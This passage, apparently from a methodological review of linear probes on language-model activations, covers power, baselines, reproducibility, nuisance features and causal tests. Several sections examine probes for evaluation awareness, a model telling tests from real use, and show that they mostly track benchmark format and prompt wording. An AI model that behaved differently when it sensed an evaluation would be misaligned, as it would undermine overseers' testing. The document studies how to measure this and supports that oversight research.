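The table applies this to the running example's separation of 3. The last column gives the number of held-out texts needed for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, calculated with σ₀ and assuming the researcher already has the best probe.

| Share of texts with the signal | Best AUROC | Held-out texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | about 10 |
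| 0.5 | 0.80 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 430 |
| 0.03 | 0.52 | 4,600 |

For weak signals, Hai and Li give a simple approximation for the smallest detectable share:

α* ≈ 2.05(z₁ + z₂)/(s√n).

Here n is the number of held-out texts, z₁ is 1.64 for a 5% false-alarm rate and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. Detecting a share half as large therefore requires four times as many texts. With s = 3 and n = 400, the approximation gives 0.085, compared with 0.105 from the full formula. If the share in an audit is below the threshold, the accurate description of a failed test is "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

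Trained probes need more than this minimum because a researcher also has to estimate the direction. In simulations, probes detected the signal half the time when its share was 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical one. Detecting a signal at a given share would therefore take roughly four to six times as many texts as the theory implies.

Hai and Li tested the formula on BERT, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and four sizes of GPT-2, with probes for gender, race, religion and age. They built sentences from templates, such as one about a young or an elderly employee, and mixed them with randomly labeled sentences that mention no group. With 300 sentences, 30% of which mentioned a group, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.73, against a predicted maximum of 0.755. They also varied this share over nine values from low to high and averaged the prediction error for each of the 24 combinations of model and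 attribute. The median of these averages was 0.015 and the maximum was 0.048.

These tests support the role of α more than the role of s, because every estimate of the separation s was above 8, and the predicted curve hardly depends on s beyond about 6.6. When Hai and Li chose s to fit the measured curves, most of the values fell between 3 and 8, probably because the trained probes performed worse than the best possible probe. Paraphrasing the templates roughly halved the estimated separations. The lowest was then 2.8, for gender in Qwen, where the formula predicts an AUROC of 0.977 and the probe reached 0.984. The tests on real models did not cover a diffuse signal with a separation of 1 or 2.

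The assumption about neutral texts can also fail. Hai and Li applied their gender probes to sentences that mention an occupation but no gender. The scores distinguished stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. The main experiment used random labels to exclude this association. When the labels instead followed the stereotype with probability 0.75, the AUROC at low shares levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 rather than falling to 0.5. A probe could therefore exceed the supposed maximum in a natural corpus by detecting a correlated attribute.

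Switching to a more flexible probe doesn't fix an underpowered test. Under the model's assumptions, the formula gives an upper limit on the performance of every classifier. Across 72 settings, a kernel classifier had a median AUROC 0.068 below the linear probe's, and a small neural network's was 0.015 below. The linear probe detected the signal in 69 settings, the kernel classifier in 46, and the neural network in 53.

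### When every probe succeeds

The opposite problem is an accuracy so close to 1 that it no longer distinguishes anything. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) followed OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code, through its training. For each of 164 elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, a probe had to tell prompts where the word plays its grammatical role from prompts where it plays another, for example inside a comment or a name. The prompts for each element came from eight basic structures, and the probe was tested on structures not used to train it.

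Probes with shuffled labels had an accuracy of 0.50, so the procedure passed the usual control. But in a copy of the model with random weights, the median accuracy was 0.65. It rose to 0.80 when Wilam probed the hidden units inside this untrained copy's feed-forward blocks for 31 elements. Random weights still pass on much of the information in the surrounding words, and the probe can learn to use it.

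A probe with an accuracy of 0.80 could easily pass a permutation test even if the network has learned nothing, because shuffling the labels only shows what accuracy a probe achieves by chance. A claim that a model has learned to represent sentiment also needs a comparison with a probe on an untrained network, which shows what accuracy a probe achieves from the input alone.

The median accuracy barely rose during training, from 0.998 at the first saved checkpoint (4 billion tokens) to 0.999 at the end (2 trillion tokens), when about nine in ten elements were at 0.99 or above. Wilam also computed a mean difference over the model's 147,456 hidden units, with each unit scaled by its ordinary variation. Between the first two checkpoints, this vector moved by a median of 8.6 times the distance between two versions computed from separately generated prompts. At around 84 billion tokens, it still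 moved by 3.6 times that distance over the same number of steps. The network's representation of the code therefore changed greatly in ways that the probe's accuracy did not show. AUROC did not show these changes either, nor did a harder contrast between two grammatical roles of the same word.

### Agreement between two halves

Even when the signal is real, the estimated direction can vary from one sample to another. To measure how much it would change with new data, a researcher can split the labelled reviews in half, again by template, compute a mean difference from each half, and take the cosine c between the two mean differences.

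Each half gives δ plus an error with some expected squared length E. When many components contribute to the error, the two errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to δ, so

c ≈ ‖δ‖²/(‖δ‖² + E).

The estimate from all the reviews is the average of the two halves. Averaging two independent errors halves the expected squared length, so the squared cosine between the full estimate and the population mean difference is about

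‖δ‖²/(‖δ‖² + E/2) = 2c/(1 + c).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict the reliability of a whole questionnaire from the correlation between its halves.

A probe can be useful even when c is low. In the earlier example with 4,096 components of equal variance, 2,000 reviews and a separation of 2, c is only 0.196. The formula gives a squared cosine of 0.33 for the full estimate, which matches the cosine of 0.57 found there. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.79 because its errors are spread across thousands of directions that each add little to the score. The same direction would be poor for steering or naming, since two thirds of its squared length is noise.

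In the running example with 400 reviews, c is about 0.82, which implies a cosine of 0.95 with δ. But the mean difference has an AUROC of only 0.79, while the best probe reaches 0.98. Agreement between halves shows that a procedure keeps finding the same direction, but not that this direction is the best one for predicting the property. For ridge probes, the formula estimates the cosine with whatever direction the chosen κ leads to, and the estimate is only approximate because each half has fewer reviews from which to estimate Σ.

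Noise alone can produce a high c if a few components hold most of the variance. In the running example, the cosine between two directions fitted to shuffled labels varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.25. If one component holds 93% of the variance, as in the middle layers of Pythia-160M, this cosine is often above 0.8 or below −0.8. The researcher should therefore average c over many random splits and compare the average with values from shuffled labels.

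An untrained network is again a useful baseline. Wilam compared vectors from two separately generated sets of prompts and found a median cosine of 0.98 to 0.99 in the trained model and 0.71 to 0.72 with random weights. Both sets used the same eight structures for each element, so the comparison tested agreement across changes in names and surrounding code but not across changes in structure.

The formula also predicts agreement only for new examples of the same kind, not for other prompt wordings. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found cosines as low as 0.07 for other wordings in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

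### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by repeatedly drawing a new sample of the same size from the original reviews, with replacement, and recalculating a figure such as the AUROC each time. The spread of the results gives an interval for that figure. As with splitting, the researcher should draw whole templates rather than individual reviews. Redrawing only the test templates, with the probe fixed, captures the uncertainty from the test sample. To include the uncertainty from training, the researcher must also redraw the training templates and refit the probe, keeping the two sets apart so that no template appears in both.

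The intervals can still be too narrow when there are few templates. Wilam resampled the eight structures for each element and had to widen the intervals for 33 of 188 elements.

Bootstrap samples overstate the stability of a direction because they all contain the noise of the original sample. A mean difference computed from a bootstrap sample equals the original estimate plus a new error of about the same size as the original one. Even with no signal, the cosine between the bootstrap estimate and the original is about 0.71. In the example with 4,096 components, the bootstrap would give a cosine of 0.77, while the true figure is 0.57.

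Dropping a random part of the data has the same weakness. Two mean differences, each computed after dropping a random 20% of the reviews, have a cosine of about 0.8 even when the labels are random. The median cosines of 0.90 and 0.81 that Gao and colleagues reported for their two logistic probes are therefore weaker evidence of a reproducible direction than they appear, although the calculation is exact only for mean differences. Computing the two directions on disjoint halves of the data avoids this problem.

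Overlap also slightly raises the convergence figures in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. If a mean difference from 100 pairs has a cosine of 0.9 with the reference, which is built from 500 pairs including those 100, its cosine with the population mean difference is about 0.87. The mean differences from two disjoint sets of 100 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.76 with each other.

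### Agreement between single pairs

The average difference across matched pairs can be reproducible even when the difference for a typical pair is almost perpendicular to it. If the differences have an average cosine of only 0.03 with one another, the error in a single difference has about 31 times the squared length of δ. Averaging 100 pairs reduces this ratio to 0.31, which is enough for a cosine of 0.87 with δ.

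Steering adds the same vector to every input, but the effect can differ between inputs. Braun and colleagues computed a mean-difference vector for each of 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using 250 multiple-choice questions per behaviour. Each question had one answer that matched the behaviour and one that didn't. They then steered the model on 500 other questions and measured the change in its preference between the two answers. On average the vectors moved the preference towards the intended answer, but on about a third of the questions they moved it the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

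Behaviours whose individual differences had higher cosines with the mean difference showed larger average effects and fewer reversals, as did behaviours with a larger standardised separation along the mean difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's later thesis on the same model and datasets, reports that both correlations are statistically significant. It also reports that the mean difference stabilised with fewer pairs for behaviours that were easier to steer, as the algebra above predicts, because agreement between pairs determines how many pairs an average needs.

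Both works use the same single model and layer, so the thesis adds analysis rather than an independent replication. The measure of agreement is also biased upward because each pair is compared with a mean that includes it. With 250 differences of pure noise, the average cosine would be 0.06 instead of zero. Leaving each pair out of the mean it is compared with removes this bias. The measure also depends on the pairing, so matching positive and negative answers at random would lower the agreement without changing the steering vector.

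### The Spectral Identifiability Principle

Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes a test of stability that requires no refitting of probes. It starts from the matrix

Γ = E[xxᵀ],

the average of xxᵀ over all activations, with labels ignored and no mean subtracted. The method assumes that the signal lies in the subspace U spanned by the k eigenvectors of Γ with the largest eigenvalues.

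Two quantities decide the outcome. The gap is the difference between the kth eigenvalue and the next one. The error Δ is the largest amount by which the sample version of Γ misstates the average squared projection along any direction. The theorem makes three statements:

- The sine of the largest angle between U and its estimate is at most Δ/gap.
- A probe that uses the estimated subspace disagrees with the best linear probe in U on a share of inputs proportional to at most (Δ/gap)^m. The exponent m describes how few inputs lie near the decision boundary.
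- The required sample size grows in proportion to log d/gap².

The researcher splits the data in half, computes Γ on each half, and estimates Δ as half the size of the difference between the two results. The probe passes if this estimate is smaller than the estimated gap.

Huang tested the theorem on simulated data with Gaussian and heavy-tailed distributions, using 100 to 1,000 examples. The measured angles stayed within the bound, and the error rate changed sharply near 500 examples, where Δ was close to the gap. Limiting extreme values helped with the heavy-tailed data. The paper gives instructions for neural networks but doesn't test them on one.

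The first bound is slightly too strong as stated. Suppose Γ has eigenvalues 1 and 0, and sampling error lowers the first to 0.4 and raises the second to 0.6. Then Δ is 0.6 and the gap is 1, so the theorem bounds the sine by 0.6. But the two eigenvectors have swapped order, so the sine is 1. Requiring Δ to be less than half the gap would rule this out.

A more serious objection is that the test assumes the signal lies in U. Γ, Δ and the gap don't depend on the labels, so a given set of activations gets the same result whether the labels mark sentiment, mark some other property or are assigned by coin toss. A pass shows that the leading eigenvectors are stable, but they may contain little of the signal.

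In the running example, with 2,000 reviews, an overall mean of zero and k = 1, the gap is about 0.51 and Δ is at most about 0.1, so the check passes easily. But the leading eigenvector has an AUROC of only 0.59, while the best linear probe reaches 0.98. A larger k includes more of the signal, but neighbouring eigenvalues soon become so close that the check fails.

If the overall mean of the activations is far from zero, the leading eigenvector of Γ mostly points along that mean, which is the same for both classes. Subtracting the overall mean does not remove δ, since the pooled covariance still contains δδᵀ/4. Huang prefers Γ to a covariance matrix on the grounds that centring would remove structure related to the label, but centring removes δ only if a separate mean is subtracted for each class.

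The check can also fail when the mean difference is reproducible because, as Huang acknowledges, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the example with 4,096 components and 2,000 reviews, sampling error in Γ far exceeds the gap, but two halves of the data would still reveal the mean difference's partial agreement with δ.

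## Testing that the direction measures the named property

A probe can pass every test in the previous section and still respond to something other than sentiment. Klein shows why with two scores, T and T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. T is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. N is 1 if a nuisance feature is present, such as the writer using the first person, and 0 if it is absent. The second score gives every positive review at least 1 and every negative review at most α, so both scores rank the reviews perfectly (an AUROC of 1). But if the nuisance changes and the sentiment does not, only T + αN changes.

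Psychologists say a score has construct validity if it measures the concept it is named after. This includes discriminant validity, which requires that the score not capture some other concept. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of a depression test that may actually measure anxiety. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so depression scores are expected to correlate with anxiety, but they should not depend on anxiety among people who are equally depressed.

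### How a nuisance enters the mean difference

Suppose the property moves activations by a vector a and the nuisance moves them by b, so that a review's activation is Ta + Nb plus noise. Half the reviews are positive, and T and N agree with probability ρ. The positive reviews then have the mean a + ρb and the negative ones (1 − ρ)b, which gives

δ = a + (2ρ − 1)b.

If a and b are perpendicular and equally long, and ρ is 0.9, the mean difference is a + 0.8b. Changing only the nuisance then moves the score 0.8 times as far as changing only the property. More reviews of the same kind do not help, because they only make the estimate of a + 0.8b more precise. The agreement between estimates from two halves of the reviews would still approach 1.

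The table compares three directions in this example, assuming noise in every direction with a standard deviation of one third of the length of a. The nuisance adds within-class variance along b, so the full discriminant gives b a weight of 0.44 instead of 0.8.

| Direction | Held-out AUROC, ρ = 0.9 | AUROC where T and N conflict | AUROC for N with T fixed | Shift from changing only N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
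| a alone | 0.983 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mean difference | 0.986 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Full discriminant | 0.992 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The direction free of the nuisance has the lowest held-out AUROC. The nuisance helps predict the label as long as the two stay correlated, so choosing probes by accuracy favors those that use it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates the extreme case, in which the activations contain no feature for the concept. Probe accuracy was about 50% when the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, and rose as the correlation grew.

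At ρ = 0.5 the term in b vanishes and δ = a. The score can still change with the nuisance if a and b overlap, because changing N shifts the score by a·b. If a and b have equal length, this shift as a fraction of the gap between classes is the cosine between a and b. For example, opinions of a restaurant's food and of its service might both move activations along a general direction for praise. Balanced data cannot remove this overlap, but the full discriminant reduces its effect. With a cosine of 0.7 and the same noise, the shift falls from 0.7 to 0.33 of the gap.

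Klein simulated both routes using artificial activations with 256 components. With perpendicular vectors, the shift rose from about 0 at ρ = 0.5 to about 0.75 at ρ = 0.9. With ρ held at 0.5, raising the overlap increased the shift by 0.83 to 0.87, while the AUROC of the ordinary probes changed by at most 0.03.

### Naming nuisances and balancing the data

A researcher can only test for a nuisance after naming it. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) recommend defining the concept and listing its likely nuisances, such as topic, style and length, before building a measure. Experts then look at texts that clearly have the property, clearly lack it or are borderline, and judge which cues seem to drive the scores.

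Unsupervised methods cannot reliably separate the concept from the nuisances. Li and colleagues give a standard argument for this. If the hidden factors behind a text are independent Gaussians with equal variance, rotating them leaves the distribution of texts unchanged, so nothing in the texts shows which axis is the concept. Labels help, but they cannot separate the concept from a nuisance that always accompanies it.

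Once the researcher has named the nuisance, they can collect equal numbers of reviews for all four combinations of T and N, which makes ρ equal to 0.5. If the data already exist, they can instead give more weight to the reviews in rare combinations. This makes the estimate noisier, because a few reviews then have much of the total weight. For the mean difference, n reweighted reviews give about the same precision as 4ρ(1 − ρ)n balanced ones, so 1,000 reviews at ρ = 0.9 are equivalent to about 360 balanced reviews.

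### Tests with labels for the nuisance

The next test holds the property fixed. The researcher measures how well the score separates reviews with the nuisance from those without it, first among the positive reviews alone and then among the negative ones. An AUROC near 0.5 in both groups means that the score ranks reviews with and without the nuisance about equally. In the example above, the mean-difference direction reaches an AUROC of 0.91.

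Coston proposes a formal test of a weaker requirement: after separate calibration for the property and the nuisance, the score should predict the property with a smaller loss. An admissions algorithm passed the test for gender but not for race. A probe can pass even when its score contains much of the nuisance, since T + αN predicts the property T perfectly and the nuisance N imperfectly for any α below 1. The test is better suited to catching a score that mostly measures the nuisance.

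A harsher test uses only the texts on which the property T and the nuisance N conflict. A probe that relies on the nuisance loses accuracy there, as the mean difference does in the table. But N is always opposite to T on those texts, so scoring them by −N alone would rank them perfectly. Klein therefore treats the conflict test as a stress test, not a measure of validity.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied this logic to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers often train probes for it on benchmark questions and real users' prompts, which differ in layout as well as purpose because many benchmark questions are multiple-choice. They also differed in length, with medians of 248 and 113 characters, so Devbunova first sampled the users' prompts to match the benchmark questions' lengths.

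The conflicting texts were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, and user prompts that a language model had rewritten in benchmark format. The table gives the percentage of each group that probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as evaluation.

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Dialogue benchmark | Users' prompts | Users' prompts in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two usual groups | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
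| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual probe's classifications depended on the benchmark layout. When users' prompts were rewritten in an academic tone without that layout, the probe still classified almost all of them as deployment, so formality alone did not explain its errors.

Training on all four groups removed most of the errors, but this does not show that the new probe detects evaluation. Its test prompts came from the same sources as its training prompts, and all conversational evaluation prompts came from a single dataset that the probe could learn to recognise. The probe also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as deployment, although those benchmarks exist to evaluate models.

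### Control tasks

An older concern was that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

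"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model, using both real labels and labels assigned at random to each distinct word. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, which gives a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the neural network could memorise the random label for each word much more easily.

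Later work questioned the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language but has one fixed label in the control task, the best strategy there is to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from a prompted language model reached 74.48% on random labels and so looked unselective, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Testing on random labels also does little to show whether a probe relies on a nuisance feature. A sentiment probe that relies on negation would do badly on random labels and so appear highly selective.

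A control task is more informative when its labels depend on a named nuisance. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning let it recover the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so position is a nuisance. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other, so they detected more than position.

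### Editing only the nuisance

Reviews in the first person may also differ from other reviews in length, subject or style, and labels for one nuisance do not control for the others. Editing a review so that only the nuisance changes is closer to an experiment. Klein did this in four settings, with probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Texts | Property | Nuisance | Edit | Edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
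| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of service | Opinion of food | People rewrote the opinion of the food | 41% |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | A language model swapped names, pronouns and gendered nouns | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | Sentiment | Negation | A language model changed, for example, "doesn't work" to "fails" | 58% |
| Amazon reviews | Sentiment | First person | A language model changed, for example, "Would recommend" to "I would recommend" | 68% |

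Two language models judged each edit without knowing which text was the original. They had to agree that the property had stayed the same, with no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. They also checked that the nuisance had changed, except in the Amazon settings, where a word list was used instead. Placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms to measure how much the scores move when neither attribute changes. The scores typically moved by 0.01 to 0.06 of the gap between the classes.

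Klein defines nuisance sensitivity as the average change in score when an edit flips only the nuisance, divided by the gap between the classes on balanced data. In the notation above, this is w·b / w·a. A value of 0 means no average effect, and 1 means the nuisance moves the score as much as the property does.

Each setting had 70 ordinary probes (mean differences, logistic probes and partial least squares at seven depths), trained on data with ρ = 0.9. The table gives nuisance sensitivity for Qwen. The second column covers probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01, and the last three compare ways of choosing a probe on separate data.

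| Setting | Equally accurate probes | Chosen by AUROC | Chosen by conflict test | Conflict test, with erasure allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.54–0.83 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Biographies | 0.09–0.42 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Amazon, negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Amazon, first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

For the restaurant probe at the top of the range, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score 83% of the way to the other class. Nuisance sensitivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.63 for Gemma's restaurant probes. Accuracy didn't reliably identify the least sensitive probes, since its rank correlation with nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Testing the response to the named property didn't identify them either, because all the most accurate restaurant probes responded strongly when an edit changed the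 opinion of the service.

The two Amazon settings show that a probe can pick up a nuisance with no natural link to sentiment if the training sample happens to link the two. Writers use the first person about equally often in negative and positive reviews (66% and 68%), while negation is much more common in negative ones. Yet when both had the same correlation with sentiment in the training data, the typical sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

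With balanced training data, the average shift stayed within 0.08 of zero in all settings except restaurants, where it reached 0.28 for Qwen. Much of this exception is explained by overlap between the directions for service and food, which had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83. Klein predicted the sensitivity of the mean difference from this geometry with an average error of 0.11. An average near zero can also result from opposite movements that cancel out. In the restaurant setting, Qwen's typical average shift was 0.07, but single edits moved the scores up or down by 0.25.

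Choosing a probe by the conflict test requires labels for the nuisance but no edits. Where the default choice was sensitive to the nuisance, using the conflict test lowered that sensitivity and reduced average AUROC by no more than 0.012. For the last column, the candidates also included logistic probes from which Klein had erased the nuisance by projecting out its mean difference within each class before fitting. The conflict test then always selected an erased probe, which reduced average AUROC by no more than 0.007. Some sensitivity remained, perhaps because the differences between two groups of texts do not exactly match the effect of an edit.

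The evidence depends on the quality of the edits. For restaurant reviews, 94% of the edits that the judges accepted were correct according to human labels, compared with 83% before filtering, but the judges also rejected half of the correct edits. Two further language models rated 12 to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits as broken or as changing a fact, the opinion or its strength. Removing a negation can make a complaint stronger even when the judges find no difference.

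Some nuisances can't be reliably edited on their own. In a fifth dataset, of online comments, Klein tried to swap the religious or sexual identity that a comment mentions while keeping its toxicity. The judges rejected most swaps because they changed the claim, as when a comment about a baker discriminating against a gay couple becomes one about a straight couple. The conflict test still worked on this dataset. The most accurate probes had an AUROC of only 0.29 to 0.43 on that test, which means they usually ranked harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

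The main results cover linear probes on averaged activations in two models of similar size. A training correlation of 0.9 is close to the natural correlation for the biographies but artificial for the first person.

### Changing the datasets and the prompts

The remaining check is to test the probe on data built differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts and tested it on four other datasets. In one of six models, the probe was near chance in most layers when it read the last token. Success on new datasets is persuasive only if those datasets break the suspected correlation. One of the four contains real conversations and the other three are benchmarks, so layout could still have helped the successful probes.

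*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) instead varies the prompts that define the direction. A researcher might contrast a prompt telling the model that it is in a monitored trial with one presenting an ordinary chat, but many other wordings would also work. Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings, combined them in all 36 ways around identical task texts, and computed a mean difference for each combination.

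Directions from the same two framings but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different combinations of framings, some of which shared one framing, had an average cosine of 0.37. In Noël's breakdown, 27% of the variance among directions was common to all combinations, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing, and 32% was specific to the deployment framing. Two directions with neither framing in common would therefore have a cosine of about 0.27.

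Directions estimated from different task texts agree almost perfectly because the design subtracts two prompts with the same task, which cancels almost everything about the task. A single text was enough to recover the direction with a cosine of 0.99.

More texts would therefore add little, but averaging over framings would help. If the 36 combinations are a fair sample, the shares above imply that their average has a cosine of about 0.83 with the common component, compared with 0.52 for a single combination. Even the common component might include a property other than the named one, such as an official tone in all six evaluation framings.

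### Can one prompt rank models?

Researchers have used such probes to ask whether larger models are more aware of evaluation, and two earlier studies found opposite trends. Noël scored each direction on 400 prompts by how far its AUROC was from 0.5, using the layer where that distance was greatest. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 combinations of evaluation and deployment framings and negative for 15. For one evaluation framing, changing only the deployment framing moved the correlation from −0.82 to +0.94.

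With only four models, such correlations could be noise. Noël split the scoring prompts in half and found that the slopes from the two halves agreed, with a reliability of 0.87 for the full set. This rules out the choice of scoring prompts as the main cause of the correlations. The agreement does not show that other models of the same sizes would follow the same trend, but both correlations kept their signs in two further model families.

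The results may vary so widely because the framings were designed as a set and their wordings are unusually varied. Noël concedes that the size of the effect depends on the set, but points out that both published correlations, from groups that each chose one framing in good faith, fall inside the range. This is weak support, because a range from −0.99 to +0.94 includes almost every possible correlation. The experiment still shows that a reasonable choice of wording can reverse the conclusion.

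To measure how much the wording matters, Noël used generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for scores that depend on choices such as the examiner or the test questions. Each such choice is a facet, and the analysis divides the variance of the scores among the facets and their interactions. Noël compared models, with framings and scoring prompts as the facets.

A framing that raises every model's score equally does not affect their ranking. A framing that raises some models' scores more than others does, and this interaction counts as error. With k framings and n blocks of scoring prompts, the generalizability coefficient is

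σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)),

where σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mf the interaction of models with framings, σ²_mi their interaction with scoring prompts, and σ²_res the rest. A value near 1 means that new framings and prompts would rank the models in the same way.

Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. The coefficient for one framing and one block of prompts was 0.018. Unlimited scoring prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Even if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest, a study would need about nine framings to reach the conventional standard of 0.80.

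These figures concern comparisons between models. If all four models were equally aware of evaluation, the variance between them would be zero even with a perfect probe, so a low coefficient alone doesn't show that the probe measures the wrong thing. The estimates also come from few models, and the coefficient ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families.

### A direction without content

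In the 400 scoring prompts, the evaluation class consists of multiple-choice questions and the deployment class consists of real users' requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, so any direction that responds to format can score well, whether or not it measures the named property.

Even a random direction does better than chance on such data. If δ and Σ are computed on the scoring prompts, a random unit vector has an expected squared gap of ‖δ‖²/d and an expected variance of tr(Σ)/d, where tr(Σ) is the sum of Σ's eigenvalues. The squared separation is therefore about ‖δ‖²/tr(Σ), which does not shrink with d if the classes differ in many directions. Noël calculated an average AUROC of 0.570 from this formula and measured 0.599, counting values below 0.5 as equally far above it. Picking the best layer raises the score further.

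The direction should therefore be compared with one computed the same way from shuffled labels. Noël took 204 prompt pairs released by an earlier study, swapped the labels in a random selection of pairs and averaged the differences. Across four models and two ways of formatting the prompts, these control directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. The real direction beat its control by two standard deviations in only three of 11 combinations of model and concept, which included refusal as a second concept.

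### Six concepts with one shared component

Different concepts can also share a nuisance variable. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied six supposed internal states, including evaluation awareness, perceived risk and confidence in one's own ability. For each state, they put one of two short instructions before the same question. For evaluation awareness, one instruction said that the model's answer would be scored, and the other said that a friend was asking casually. They computed a mean difference for each state in five models.

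The first principal component of the six mean differences explained 68% to 97% of their variance. Li and colleagues interpret it as a shared signal that "the prompt has been modified". If so, six probes with different names would mostly measure one thing. This interpretation is uncertain because both prompts in every pair contain an added instruction, so the effect of merely adding one should cancel in the difference. One mean difference much longer than the others could also produce a dominant component. Scaling the six vectors to equal length and comparing their cosines would help distinguish these explanations.

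Li and colleagues argue that trained logistic probes avoid the problem, because the six probe directions were nearly perpendicular, with cosines of at most 0.25. But estimation noise also makes directions nearly perpendicular when activations have many components. In the smallest model, the probe for one state was only 50% accurate, and all the cosines were below 0.08. To interpret a low cosine between the directions for two concepts, a researcher also needs the cosine between two directions for the same concept, fitted on separate data.

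They also tested the probes on factual questions from a new dataset, where accuracy averaged 81% for the Qwen models. However, the instructions before the questions used the same templates as in training, so a probe that only detected phrases such as "your answer will be scored" would also have passed. Only a test with newly worded instructions could have revealed this.

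## Testing whether the model uses the direction

Even a probe that measures sentiment correctly may be reading information that the model does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences with the main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences from one network's activations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses. Replacing the pretrained word vectors with random ones lowered the accuracy to about 61%, which means that much of the information about tense came from the pretrained vectors.

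Language models can carry unused information in the same way. Each layer adds its output to the activation it receives, so information can pass through many layers that don't use it.

Let z be the output of interest, such as the log odds of "great" over "terrible" as the next word, and let g be its gradient with respect to the activation. A small change Δx in the activation changes z by about g·Δx. A probe's AUROC depends on w, δ and Σ, but not on g, so it cannot show whether the model uses the direction. As *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions.

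This fourth claim is necessary for explaining a model's behaviour. Anyone who claims that a model recommended a film because it represented the reviews as favourable has to show that the representation affected the recommendation. A detector doesn't need the fourth claim, because its score only has to track the property on the inputs it will receive.

### Three interventions

Researchers test for use by changing the activation along w and observing the output. With w scaled to a length of one, they can do this in three ways:

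- **Adding the direction** replaces x with x + αw and changes z by about α(g·w). A change in output shows that the direction can affect it. But α may be so large that the activation takes values that never occur with ordinary text.
- **Projecting out the direction** sets w·x to the same value for every input. If the behaviour disappears, the output depended on that component. Some researchers call this a necessity check.
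- **Exchanging the component** takes w·x from a source input and puts it into a base input, which changes the base activation by (w·x_source − w·x_base)w. If w carries sentiment, a model reading a negative review with a positive review's component should respond as if the review were positive. The component keeps a natural size because a real input produced it.

To first order, all three effects are proportional to g·w. The exchange is the most demanding test because we can predict how far the output should move as well as which way.

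### Controls

Almost any large change to an activation will affect the output, so a researcher should compare w with random directions. For projections and exchanges, those directions should have about the same variance as w. In the running example, the within-class variance is 0.32 along δ but averages 0.05 along a random direction. An exchange along δ therefore typically moves the activation about 2.5 times as far, which could by itself explain a larger effect. If the control direction is instead the difference between two random reviews of the same class, the average variance rises to about 0.3.

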